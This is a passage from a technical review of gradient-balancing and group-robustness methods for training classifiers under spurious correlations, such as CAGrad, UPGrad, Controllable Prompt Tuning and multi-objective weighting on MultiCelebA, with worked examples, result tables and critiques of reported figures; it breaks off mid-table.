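Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, start from the mean of the gradients, $\bar g$, and change it by a limited amount. Their method, CAGrad, solves

$$\max_d\;\min_i\;\nabla\ell_i\cdot d\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|d-\bar g\|\le c\,\|\bar g\|,$$

and steps along $-d$. Among all the vectors near the mean gradient, it picks the one with the largest gain for the group that gains least. As with MGDA, the dual problem has one unknown per group. Writing $g_w=\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i$, CAGrad finds the weights that minimise $g_w\cdot\bar g+c\|\bar g\|\|g_w\|$ and then sets

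$$d=\bar g+c\,\|\bar g\|\,\frac{g_w}{\|g_w\|}.$$

With $c=0$ this is ordinary gradient descent on the mean of the group losses. As $c$ grows, the second term dominates, so the best weights make $g_w$ shortest and the direction approaches MGDA's. In the two-group example, the two directions already match at $c=0.63$.

The table compares the rules on this example, first at the starting point and then when the majority is nearly fitted and its gradient is ten times shorter. A negative gain means the loss rises.

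| Rule | Step at the start | Majority's gain | Minority's gain | Step, nearly fitted | Majority's gain | Minority's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | (0.55, −0.4) | −0.025 | 0.95 |
| PCGrad | (2.7, 0.9) | 4.5 | 1.8 | (1.35, −0.45) | 0.045 | 1.8 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.5$ | (1.40, 0.10) | 1.6 | 1.29 | (0.70, −0.10) | 0.051 | 0.80 |
| MGDA | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0.16, 0.12) | 0.040 | 0.04 |

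PCGrad's steps are long partly because it adds the gradients instead of averaging them. When $c$ is below 1, CAGrad's step shrinks to zero only if the mean gradient does, so unlike MGDA, it cannot stall when the majority is nearly fitted. However, it may raise a group's loss. In the nearly fitted case, any $c$ below 0.16 raises the majority's loss.

Liu and colleagues prove that, for $c$ below 1 and a small enough step size, CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the mean loss. In the one-parameter example, it moves from $\theta=0.05$, where average-loss training ends, to $\theta=0.5$. Sampling every group equally often minimises the same mean, so CAGrad can find a better model only by taking a different path through a non-convex landscape. On a test problem with two steep valleys, ordinary gradient descent got stuck from two of five starting points and CAGrad from none. Liu and colleagues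 note that the gradient of another objective, which for robustness might be Group DRO's weighted loss, could replace the mean gradient, but they leave this to future work. Their experiments cover multi-task and reinforcement learning but do not test group losses under a spurious correlation.

### Jacobian descent

*Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, the paper that introduced UPGrad, puts these rules into a common form. The group gradients are the rows of a matrix, the Jacobian, and each method is a function, called an aggregator, that turns this matrix into one update. Quinton and Rey ask for three properties:

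- No group's loss rises to first order.
- Each gradient contributes in proportion to its length.
- The update is a weighted sum of the gradients.

Of the eleven aggregators compared, only UPGrad has all three properties for any number of objectives. MGDA lacks the second property, PCGrad lacks the first, and CAGrad lacks both of these. With two groups, PCGrad's step is exactly twice UPGrad's, so they differ in direction only when there are three or more groups.

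For smooth convex losses, Quinton and Rey prove that UPGrad's losses converge to the Pareto front if its weights stay bounded, a stronger guarantee than Pareto stationarity. In the earlier example with losses $u^2$ and $(v-1)^2$, where MGDA stopped short of the front, UPGrad brings both losses to zero. It still does not favour any point on the front over another, and in the one-parameter example it stays at the first point it reaches between 0 and 1.

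Most of these rules need only the inner products of the gradients to choose their weights. Quinton and Rey compute the inner products without storing every gradient in full, which cut memory use by 87% to 93% in their experiments.

Those experiments treat every training example as its own objective, on six image datasets cut down to 1,024 training images each. UPGrad reached 73.0% test accuracy on satellite images, compared with 68.5% for averaging the gradients, and was within half a percentage point of averaging on the other five datasets. Quinton and Rey suggest that UPGrad keeps easy examples from outweighing hard ones early in training. If so, it might protect minority examples without group labels, but these datasets can't be used to check this because none has a known spurious attribute.

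*Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence on general-purpose rules. They trained networks on group losses for portraits in which both gender and age correlate with the label. Mean accuracy over four groups was 79.2% with equal weights, 82.3% with MGDA, 81.9% with GradNorm (which balances gradient lengths) and 78.9% with MoCo (which corrects for noise in the gradients). The comparison does not include PCGrad, CAGrad or UPGrad, and MGDA's three-point gain may not carry over to them because they respond differently to a group with a short gradient.

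## Steering training towards equal group losses

When two groups conflict, MGDA lowers both losses by the same amount, so a minority group that starts with a higher loss still has a higher loss after the update. Phan and colleagues wanted updates that also close the gap between the losses. They object that MGDA favours groups with small gradients and that Group DRO overfits small groups. Their method, Controllable Prompt Tuning, combines two separable ideas: a balancing rule that sets the group weights at each step, and prompt tuning, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest of the network fixed.

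### Measuring balance with entropy

The balancing rule first turns the losses into proportions with the softmax function:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

The entropy of these proportions, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, reaches its maximum of $\log K$ when all $K$ losses are equal. It approaches zero when one loss is far above the rest. Phan and colleagues derive the direction that raises the entropy fastest, and their formula simplifies to

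$$d_{\text{ent}}=\sum_i p_i\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\,\nabla\ell_i,\qquad \bar\ell=\sum_j p_j\ell_j,$$

with the parameters moving along $-d_{\text{ent}}$. Groups with a loss above the weighted mean $\bar\ell$ get positive weight, and groups below it get negative weight, which pushes their losses up.

In the two-group example, the losses of 0.2 and 1.5 give proportions of 0.21 and 0.79. The entropy is 0.52, out of a possible 0.69, and

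$$d_{\text{ent}}=0.22\,\big[(-1,1)-(-1,-2)\big]=(0,\,0.66).$$

A step along $(0,-0.66)$ reduces the weight on the background and leaves the weight on the bird unchanged. The bird feature helps both groups equally, so changing its weight would not affect the gap between their losses. The minority's loss falls at a rate of 0.66 while the majority's rises at 1.31, so two thirds of the narrowing comes from the rise in the majority's loss.

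### Choosing the group weights

To limit this harm, the method uses $d_{\text{ent}}$ only as a guide. The actual update is an ordinary weighted combination of the group gradients, $d(w)=\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i$, with no negative weights. In the strict version, the weights solve

$$\max_w\; d(w)\cdot d_{\text{ent}}\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(w)\cdot\nabla\ell_k\ge 0\ \text{ for every } k.$$

This is a linear programme with one unknown per group. It always has a solution, because MGDA's weights satisfy the constraints. Phan and colleagues describe the objective as equivalent to maximising the cosine between the two directions, but the inner product also increases with the length of $d(w)$, so the two objectives can give different weights.

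With weight $w$ on the minority, $d(w)$ is $(-1,3w-2)$ in the example, and the objective grows with $w$. The majority's gain is $5-6w$, so the constraint limits $w$ to at most $5/6$. The resulting step, $(1,-0.5)$, lowers the minority's loss at a rate of 1.5 and leaves the majority's unchanged to first order. The majority's gain is exactly zero because linear programmes have solutions at the edge of the permitted region.

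Training uses looser constraints until the losses balance. The loss of the worst group still must not rise, but every other group need only do as well as it would under the entropy direction:

$$d(w)\cdot\nabla\ell_k\ge d_{\text{ent}}\cdot\nabla\ell_k.$$

In the example, this lets the majority's loss rise at a rate of up to 1.31. The programme puts all the weight on the minority, since that raises the majority's loss at a rate of only 1. The resulting step is $(1,-1)$, the same as Group DRO's in the limit.

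The table compares the rules at the starting point and when the majority is nearly fitted.

| Rule | Step at the start | Majority's gain | Minority's gain | Step, nearly fitted | Majority's gain | Minority's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0.16, 0.12) | 0.040 | 0.04 |
| Strict constraints | (1, −0.5) | 0 | 1.5 | (0.40, −0.20) | 0 | 0.60 |
| Relaxed constraints | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | (0.60, −0.47) | −0.034 | 1.07 |
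| Group DRO, in the limit | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | (1, −1) | −0.1 | 2 |

MGDA nearly stops making progress when the majority is almost fitted, and both versions avoid this. However, Phan and colleagues describe their update as benefiting all groups simultaneously, which the relaxed constraints do not guarantee.

Strict constraints, which forbid any increase in a group's loss, can prevent training from reaching equal losses. In the one-parameter example, average-loss training ends at $\theta=0.05$, and any move from there raises one of the losses, so the strict constraints allow no move. The relaxed constraints allow a step towards $\theta=0.5$, where the losses are equal.

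Under the relaxed rule, the permitted harm to the majority grows with the gap between the losses up to a gap of about 1.5, then shrinks because the softmax saturates. Oddly, beyond that point the rule permits less harm to the majority as the minority falls further behind. With the example's gradients, the rule reaches Group DRO's step only for gaps between about 0.77 and 2.61, and at a gap of 5 the step is $(1,-0.6)$.

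With three or more groups, the relaxed constraints can also be impossible to satisfy. This happens, for example, with a single parameter and three groups whose losses are 1.5, 1.4 and 0.2 and whose gradients are −1, −1 and 10. The entropy direction would lower the second group's loss at a rate of 1.51, mostly by raising the third group's loss. Non-negative weights can lower the second group's loss at a rate of at most 1, so an implementation needs a fallback for such steps.

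### After the losses balance

Once $d_{\text{ent}}$ is shorter than a small threshold, the method gives every group equal weight. This stage does not guarantee common descent either. It may cover much of training for a large network, because a network that fits every training image has group losses near zero, and the softmax depends only on differences between losses. For losses of 0.001 and 0.01, the proportions are 49.8% and 50.2%, nearly equal even though one loss is ten times the other. In an appendix, Phan and colleagues mention a variant that divides each loss by the total instead, which would give 9% and 91%.

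The control vector $c$ sets unequal targets for the group losses. The method multiplies each group's loss by a chosen number $c_k$ and then applies the same rule. This steers the losses towards values inversely proportional to $c_k$, as Tchebycheff scalarisation with the same weights usually does. After the switch to equal weights, the method minimises a fixed weighted sum of the group losses, with weights proportional to $c$.

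The design closely resembles EPO Search, a multi-task method from *Multi-Task Learning with User Preferences* (Debabrata Mahapatra and Vaibhav Rajan, 2020). Given a user's preference vector $r$, it looks for a Pareto-optimal point where all the products $r_i\ell_i$ are equal. The original version measures imbalance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normalised products and the uniform distribution. That divergence equals $\log K$ minus the entropy, so minimising it is the same as maximising the entropy in the appendix variant, with $r$ as the control vector.

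EPO Search alternates between a mode that balances the losses and one that lowers them all. Mahapatra and Rajan explain in *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) that a search that only lowers losses cannot reach a target where some loss is higher than at the start. Their balancing mode therefore allows "carefully controlled ascent". It can give an objective a negative weight, whereas Phan and colleagues' rule raises a loss only as a side effect of lowering another.

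Mahapatra and Rajan prove that EPO Search converges to the preferred point under mild assumptions. Following the original measure of imbalance takes the losses to the target along a curved path, so they also replace it and test two alternatives that give shorter paths. Phan and colleagues prove only that their direction raises the entropy, not that their method converges.

Equal losses are also a questionable target when some groups are harder than others. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) considers patient groups with different medical tests on record. Even if the patients come from the same population, the lowest achievable loss can be higher for the group with fewer tests. The paper therefore compares groups by excess loss, the quantity that minimax regret uses.

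The balancing rule can stall in this situation. In the earlier label-noise example, the noisy group has a loss of 0.5 and the clean group has a loss of 0.4, so any weight on the clean group would widen the gap. The linear programme therefore puts all the weight on the noisy group, whose gradient is zero, and the parameters stop changing. A suitable control vector would fix this, but choosing it requires knowing how low each group's loss can go.

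### Results on four datasets

Phan and colleagues tested the balancing rule in two forms. In the first, they trained a whole ResNet-50. In the second, they used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and trained only a classification layer and a few extra vectors, called prompts, that join the sequence at each layer. On Waterbirds, the second form trains about 94,000 parameters. That is the advertised 0.4% of the 23.5 million parameters in a ResNet-50, but about 0.1% of those in the transformer itself.

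The task in the MetaShift dataset is to tell cats from dogs. The training cats appear with sofas and beds and the training dogs with benches and bikes, while all the test animals appear with shelves. The ISIC dataset contains images of benign and malignant skin lesions, with artefacts such as hair, ink and rulers. The ISIC row gives the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, so guessing scores 50%. The other rows give worst-group accuracy.

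| Dataset | Average-loss training | Group DRO | Balancing rule, ResNet-50 | Balancing rule, prompt-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.0% | 86.7% | 91.9% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 45.0% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| MetaShift | 62.1% | 66.0% | 76.9% | 77.0% |
| ISIC (AUROC) | 36.4% | 36.4% | – | 64.9% |

The transformer's average accuracy was 96.3% on Waterbirds and 93.2% on CelebA, so its high worst-group accuracy came with little loss of average accuracy. For the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, however, the paper reports an average of 90.9%, below the worst group's 91.9%. A weighted average across groups cannot be lower than the worst group's accuracy, so at least one figure must be wrong. If the two figures were swapped, the lead over Group DRO is 4.2 points instead of 5.2.

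Most of the baseline figures come from other papers, and the choice of paper affects the comparison. The upweighting results match those of Sagawa and colleagues for equal sampling, but the Group DRO results are lower than the 91.4% and 88.9% they reported for Waterbirds and CelebA. The balancing rule with a ResNet-50 beats those two figures by only 0.5 and 2.5 points. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% on Waterbirds by retraining just the last layer of a ResNet-50, a point higher than the balancing rule with the same network.

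The small leads on CelebA are also uncertain because the test set has only 180 blond men. The strongest competing method scored 91.0%, one point below the transformer. If blond men are the worst group, that difference amounts to fewer than two photographs. The standard deviation of 0.3 between training runs does not include this uncertainty, because every run uses the same test images.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, found a similar problem with a different kind of prompt, written instructions for a language model. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts improved worst-group balanced accuracy by 1.9 points over the starting prompt. If none of the 36 had been better than the starting prompt, picking the highest-scoring one would still have shown an average gain of 2.7 points by chance.

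The leads on MetaShift and ISIC are larger. DISC, the best of the other methods, scored 73.5% on MetaShift and 55.1% on ISIC. But the MetaShift validation set is 81 images with shelves, the test background, so the researchers could choose settings that suit it. On ISIC, they compared a prompt-tuned transformer with ResNet-50 baselines and did not run the balancing rule on a ResNet-50, so the rule's effect cannot be separated from the model's. The AUROC of 64.9% on ISIC is also poor in absolute terms.

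### How much comes from the balancing rule

On MetaShift, Phan and colleagues also trained both networks with equal group weights throughout:

| Network | Equal weights | Balancing rule |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fully trained | 62.8% | 76.9% |
| Vision transformer, prompt-tuned | 74.7% | 77.0% |

The rule adds 14.1 points on the ResNet-50 but only 2.3 on the transformer, where the equal-weights runs have a standard deviation of 2.5. The transformer therefore keeps most of its advantage over ordinary training without the rule. The paper does not report this ablation on Waterbirds or CelebA, so it is unclear how close equal weights would have come to the 93.5%. A vision transformer of the same size, fully fine-tuned on higher-resolution images, reached 89.3%.

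The number of prompts makes little difference. A single prompt per layer gave 92.9% on Waterbirds and sixteen gave 93.9%, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.7.

The fairest comparison with Group DRO uses CLIP, a pair of image and text networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird". For this comparison, Phan and colleagues ran all three methods themselves on the same networks, training either prompts for the text network or the last layers. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

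| CLIP image network | Part trained | Average-loss training | Group DRO | Balancing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Prompts | 64.6% | 76.7% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-101 | Prompts | 67.2% | 74.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-101 | Last layers | 69.4% | 74.9% | 75.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Prompts | 82.2% | 85.5% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Last layer | 77.4% | 88.5% | 89.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | Prompts | 84.3% | 90.5% | 91.9% |

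The balancing rule beats Group DRO in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.9 points. The paper gives no standard deviations for these runs, but six wins out of six are unlikely to be luck alone. The Group DRO baseline also looks fair, since *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), a later method for fine-tuning CLIP, reports similar Group DRO results of 75.1% with ResNet-50 and 90.8% with ViT-L/14. When Phan and colleagues replaced CLIP's image network with one trained separately from the text network, accuracy fell in most cases, but the rule still beat Group DRO by 3.6 points with a ResNet-50 and 3.1 points with a ViT-B/16.

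In another test, they corrupted 20%, 40% or 60% of the Waterbirds labels. The balancing rule beat plain prompt tuning on the worst group by 4.8, 3.0 and 3.3 points respectively, with standard deviations of one to three points. They did not include Group DRO in this comparison, although noisy labels were one of their stated reasons for replacing it.

Prompt tuning alone does not reliably make a model robust. In the tests above, it raised worst-group accuracy over untrained CLIP even with average-loss training, but *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) found that plain prompt tuning can worsen group robustness.

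### What the control vector changes

Phan and colleagues tried different control vectors on CelebA, training for one pass through the data:

| Setting | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men | Unweighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 92.0% | 92.5% | 91.5% | 86.1% | 90.5% |
| Equal targets | 92.9% | 93.4% | 92.8% | 91.7% | 92.7% |
| $c=2$ for blond men | 92.0% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 95.6% | 93.0% |
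| $c=2$ for blond women | 91.2% | 91.8% | 95.2% | 95.0% | 93.3% |

The paper prints a mean of 89.4% for Group DRO, but its four group accuracies average 90.5%.

Doubling a group's coefficient raises that group's accuracy, as intended. It also raises the unweighted mean slightly and lowers the worst group's accuracy, because the non-blond groups get worse. The control is not very precise, since doubling the coefficient for blond women raised accuracy for blond men by 3.3 points, nearly as much as doubling the blond men's own coefficient did. Both changes may mostly make the classifier more likely to predict "blond", which changing the decision threshold could do without retraining.

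On Waterbirds, giving the two majority groups coefficients of 2 and 1.5 had the opposite effect on CLIP. With ViT-L/14, average accuracy rose from 95.6% to 97.0% and worst-group accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.2%. These results are all accuracies, so they do not show whether the losses reached the requested ratios.

Each new control vector requires another training run, so prompt tuning is used to keep the computation manageable. With CLIP, one pass through the data takes about 0.3 seconds on an A100 graphics processor because the image network stays fixed. The linear programme adds only a small overhead. Phan and colleagues suggest replacing the separate runs with a hypernetwork, a network that takes the control vector as input and produces the prompts. The survey *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) describes an existing multi-task version that builds on EPO Search and outputs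 a whole network for any preference vector, but is harder to train.

No one seems to have independently rerun the balancing rule so far. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* compares its method with Group DRO and last-layer retraining, among others, but not with Controllable Prompt Tuning. Qi Lei, one of Controllable Prompt Tuning's three authors, has since worked on *Elastic Representation* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which does not steer group losses. It penalises the size of the network's last-layer representation, and presents this as a way to avoid the loss of overall accuracy that comes with prioritising minority groups.

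## Several spurious correlations at once and the definition of groups

Every method so far combines the losses of groups defined in advance, usually by class and a single spurious attribute. Natural images often contain several spurious attributes, also called shortcuts. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When Li, Evtimov and colleagues (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2022) put a similar watermark on every validation image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Earlier work had found that such networks also rely on backgrounds and textures.

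### Removing one shortcut at a time

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two shortcuts together. A classifier must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears against an urban or country background and beside an urban or country object, such as a stop sign or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car's class 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. Many methods that reduced a network's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on the other.

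Suppose training gives equal total weight to cars with matching and non-matching backgrounds. The background then no longer predicts the class, but the object still matches the class 95% of the time in both groups. A classifier can make up for losing the background as a predictor by relying more on the object.

Removing one shortcut can lower accuracy on some groups even if reliance on the other stays the same. Alavi (2026) proves this in *Peel, Don't Whack* for a linear model in which each feature adds to the score for the correct class when it matches the class and subtracts from it when it doesn't. Suppose the car contributes 1, the background shortcut 1.5 and the object shortcut 1. If only the background doesn't match, the score is $1-1.5+1=0.5$ and the classifier is right. Removing the object shortcut lowers the score to $-0.5$ and makes the classifier wrong, because the object had been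 compensating for the background. If neither shortcut matches, removing the object shortcut raises the score from $-1.5$ to $-0.5$. In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy.

Alavi found the same pattern on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as the second shortcut. Training on images with swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark did not match the class fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing the watermark shortcut instead lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on images where only the background did not match. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

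Measuring each group's loss separately reveals this kind of harm. Suppose a linear classifier puts weight $a$ on the core feature and weights $b_1$ and $b_2$ on two shortcuts. Its margins are $a+b_1+b_2$ when both shortcuts agree with the class, $a+b_1-b_2$ and $a-b_1+b_2$ when only one does, and $a-b_1-b_2$ when neither does. Raising $a$ increases all four margins, while raising either $b_1$ or $b_2$ increases two and decreases the other two. Kim and colleagues therefore treat a conflict between groups as a sign that the model is using a shortcut.

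### Grouping by agreement with the class majority

In their method, an attribute of an example is *guiding* (G) if its value is the most common one in the example's class, and *conflicting* (C) otherwise. With $D$ attributes this makes $2^D$ groups, so two attributes give GG, GC, CG and CC.

Kim and colleagues also built a benchmark, MultiCelebA, from the CelebA portraits. The classifier must recognise high cheekbones, and the spurious attributes are gender and age, in that order. The training groups are:

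| Group | High cheekbones | Low cheekbones |
|---|---|---|
| GG | 44,582 young women | 16,220 older men |
| GC | 2,200 older women | 800 young men |
| CG | 2,200 young men | 800 older women |
| CC | 110 older men | 40 young women |

The usual grouping by class and attributes would keep all eight cells separate, and the smallest would have 40 images. Kim's grouping merges each row, so its smallest group has 150. The difference is larger with more classes. For ten digits and two spurious colours, Kim's grouping gives 4 groups instead of 40.

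Merging also puts every class in every group. A group that contains only waterbirds has a low loss if the classifier calls everything a waterbird, so the gradients of two single-class groups can conflict because they favour predicting different classes. For example, an untrained linear classifier for Waterbirds with a weight for the bird, a weight for the background and a constant term has gradients proportional to $(-1,-1,-1)$ for waterbirds on water and $(-1,1,1)$ for landbirds on water. These conflict only because of the constant term. If the classes are equally common within each merged group, the gradients become $(-1,-1,0)$ for the majority and $(-1,1,0)$ for the minority, which do not conflict.

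The grouping works as intended only if the most common attribute value differs between classes. In CivilComments, most toxic and most non-toxic comments mention no gender, so every comment that mentions one would count as conflicting, regardless of its class. Kim and colleagues conclude that CivilComments is not a suitable test for multiple spurious correlations. The same problem arises for hair colour on CelebA if the rule is applied literally, because women make up most of the blond portraits and a narrow majority of the others.

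### Two terms in the weight loss

The group weights are the softmax of adjustable numbers $\alpha_i$, one for each group. Training works as follows:

1. Draw a batch with equally many examples from each group, and take a gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i\ell_i$.
2. After every $U$ such steps, compute the group gradients and take a gradient step on the $\alpha_i$ to reduce the weight loss
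$$\sum_i w_i\ell_i+\lambda\Big\|\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i\Big\|^2.$$
3. Increase $\lambda$ in proportion to the squared length of the combined gradient.

The second term is $\lambda$ times MGDA's objective, a squared length that is zero only at a Pareto stationary point. The coefficient $\lambda$ acts as a Lagrange multiplier for the requirement to reach such a point. It starts at zero and can only rise, because the squared length is never negative. The losses therefore determine the weights at first, and the gradients gradually become the main influence.

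### The claim to reach the minimax Pareto solution

Kim and colleagues state that this procedure encourages the model to reach the minimax Pareto solution, but the form of the loss that sets the group weights suggests otherwise. Kim's rule minimises the weighted loss plus a multiple of the squared gradient length, so its first term favours groups with low losses. The dual of the linearised minimax step instead maximises the weighted loss minus such a multiple, which favours groups with high losses.

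In the two-group example, with weight $w$ on the minority, the weight loss is

$$0.2+1.3w+\lambda\big(1+(3w-2)^2\big).$$

For fixed $\lambda$ it is lowest at $w=2/3-0.072/\lambda$, or at zero if that is negative. The minimax dual with $\eta=2\lambda$ gives $w=2/3+0.072/\lambda$, capped at 1. The two weights differ from MGDA's weight of $2/3$ by the same amount in opposite directions.

| $\lambda$ | Minority's weight, Kim's rule | Minority's loss changes at | Minority's weight, minimax dual |
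|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | +0.08 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | −0.57 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.59 | −0.78 | 0.74 |
| Very large | 0.67 | −1 | 0.67 |

The actual algorithm starts with equal weights and moves them gradually. With the losses and gradients held fixed and a step size of 0.01 (the value used on MultiCelebA), the minority's weight falls to about 0.48 over the first 30 updates. It then rises towards $2/3$ as $\lambda$ grows, but does not exceed it. So while the minority has the higher loss, the rule gives it less weight than MGDA would.

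In the one-parameter example, this can lead training away from the minimax Pareto solution, $\theta=0.5$. Suppose training starts at $\theta=0.05$ with equal weights. If the weights stayed fixed, $\theta$ would reach 0.5. But the majority has the lower loss, and cancelling the gradients at $\theta=0.05$ would also require a majority weight of 0.95, so both terms shift weight to the majority. The parameter $\theta$ rises and the minority weight falls until they are equal, somewhere below 0.5, and then both drift towards zero. The solution $\theta=0.5$ is an unstable equilibrium, since any small departure makes one group's loss lower than the other's and draws more weight to that group.

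Kim and colleagues answer this objection. With equal sampling, a batch of 512 contains 128 examples from the CC group, which has only 150 images, so the network soon memorises those images. The CC group then has the lowest training loss and the highest test loss, and favouring low-loss groups gives it more weight. MGDA also favours groups with short gradients, which has the same effect. In their runs on MultiCelebA, the weight of the CC group rose, while Group DRO's weights for the two smallest groups fell.

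This reasonably explains why the rule can improve test accuracy, but it does not establish the minimax claim. On the training losses, the rule moves away from the minimax solution. On the test losses, it moves towards that solution only if the group with the lowest training loss has the highest test loss. That may hold for a group of 150 images but fail for a larger minority group or early in training. Kim and colleagues support the claim with measured losses and weights but do not prove it.

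### Results with two or more spurious attributes

The main score on MultiCelebA is unbiased accuracy, which averages accuracy over the four groups with equal weight and counts the two classes equally within each group. Upweighting multiplies each example's loss by a factor inversely proportional to the size of its group. LISA trains on blends of two images.

| Training | Average | CC group | Unbiased |
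|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 97.0% | 19.0% | 63.8% |
| Equal sampling | 82.6% | 75.6% | 78.3% |
| Upweighting | 83.4% | 78.7% | 79.4% |
| Group DRO | 83.5% | 74.6% | 78.4% |
| LISA | 84.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Kim and colleagues | 84.3% | 82.6% | 82.9% |

The lead over Group DRO is 4.5 points on unbiased accuracy and 8 points on the CC group, both well above the variation between the three runs. The mean of the group accuracies for average-loss training is 66.2%, so the printed 63.8% looks like an error. All the robust methods lose more than 12 points of average accuracy, far more than on Waterbirds, probably because cheekbones are harder to judge than birds and the shortcuts contributed more to average accuracy.

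Kim and colleagues also tested the same networks on attributes that had no labels in training. With an open mouth as a third conflicting attribute, their method reached 70.0% accuracy on the hardest group, against 61.4% for Group DRO. Adding a smile as a fourth lowered these figures to 43.1% and 29.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so both networks still relied on the unlabelled attributes.

On UrbanCars images where both background and object conflict with the class, Kim and colleagues' multi-objective method reached 87.6% accuracy, against 80.8% for LISA, 80.0% for upweighting and 75.2% for Group DRO. Stronger baselines might narrow this lead. In Alavi's runs, worst-group accuracy was 80.5% for Group DRO and 86.9% for last-layer retraining. Kim and colleagues report only 44.5% for last-layer retraining, but they restricted it to the training set instead of the balanced held-out data it normally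 uses. Their scores also differ slightly from worst-group accuracy because they average the two classes instead of taking the lower one.

Multi-Color MNIST shows digits on a background with one colour on the left half and another on the right. The left colour matches the digit's usual colour 99% of the time and the right colour 95%. Group DRO did better than Kim's method on the hardest group, with 52.3% against 48.1%. Kim's method had the higher unbiased accuracy, 80.0% against 78.7%, but the standard deviations are 2.0 and 2.7 points. Following earlier work, the researchers chose the settings for this dataset on the test set, so the absolute figures are probably too high.

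The differences are small with a single spurious attribute. Kim's method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.8% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA, compared with 89.9% and 88.9% for Group DRO in the same table. Sagawa and colleagues' original Group DRO result on Waterbirds was 0.4 points below Kim's.

### Which parts of the method matter

Kim and colleagues trained on MultiCelebA with different rules for the weights, all using their own grouping:

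| Group weights | CC group | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | 78.4% | 79.2% |
| Loss term only | 78.0% | 77.3% |
| Gradient term only (MGDA) | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Both terms | 82.6% | 82.9% |
| Group DRO | 71.8% | 78.8% |

Plain MGDA accounts for nearly all of the gain. The loss term, which distinguishes the method from MGDA, lowers accuracy by 1.9 points when used alone and adds 0.6 points when combined with the gradient term. With three runs per row and standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4, the 0.6-point difference may be real but is small. Another possible explanation for the gain is that the gradient term leads to flatter minima, which often generalise better. Kim and colleagues support this with their finding that the loss surface curved more sharply when they reduced the term's weight.

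The grouping matters about as much as the weights. The full method fell from 82.9% to 79.2% with groups by class and attributes, and to 78.6% with groups by attributes alone. But the grouping gave other methods little or no benefit. It raised Group DRO's unbiased accuracy by only 0.4 points and lowered its accuracy on the CC group from 74.6% to 71.8%. Subsampling, which discards images until all groups are the same size, fell from 77.7% to 73.3%. This may be because 73% of the images in each merged group have high cheekbones, so equal group sizes no longer balance the classes.

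The ablations are harder to interpret because the run with fixed equal weights and the run with the full method on class-by-attribute groups, which should be different experiments, gave nearly the same results. Their six accuracies differ by at most 0.2 points, and their standard deviations are almost identical. The weights may have barely changed in the second run, or both runs may have used the same eight groups. If the groups were the same, no row shows what equal weights achieve with the new grouping, and the 3.1-point gain from MGDA would partly reflect the grouping.

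The balance between groups also depends on $U$, the number of model steps between weight updates. Going from $U=1$ to $U=30$ raised accuracy on the CC group from 80.8% to 85.0% and lowered accuracy on the GG group from 84.2% to 79.3%. Unbiased accuracy stayed at about 83%, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence that the method is insensitive to $U$, but the different trade-offs between groups are hard to reconcile with a single minimax Pareto solution.

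### Groups that miss the shortcut

All these methods assume that someone knows which attributes are spurious. An alternative is to find groups on which the model does badly and balance those. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*. They built four datasets of digits, chest X-rays, portraits and online comments, each with a spurious attribute $A$ and a second attribute $S$. In the X-rays, the class is whether the patient has fluid around the lungs, $A$ is a pacemaker and $S$ is the patient's sex. The spurious attribute agrees with the class in 95% of examples with one value of $S$ and 80% of those with the other. A model that relies on $A$ therefore shows a performance gap between the two $S$ groups, although $S$ is not the cause.

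Alloula and colleagues trained with 15 groupings, using Group DRO and equal sampling. The best grouping raised the AUROC on balanced test data by more than 0.07 compared with training on the average loss, and the worst lowered it by up to 0.08. The table gives accuracy for the worse-off $S$ group, averaged over the two methods. Standard deviations are about 2 points.

| Groups used in training | Divergence from balanced data | Worse-off $S$ group |
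|---|---|---|
| None (average loss) | 0.527 | 70.5% |
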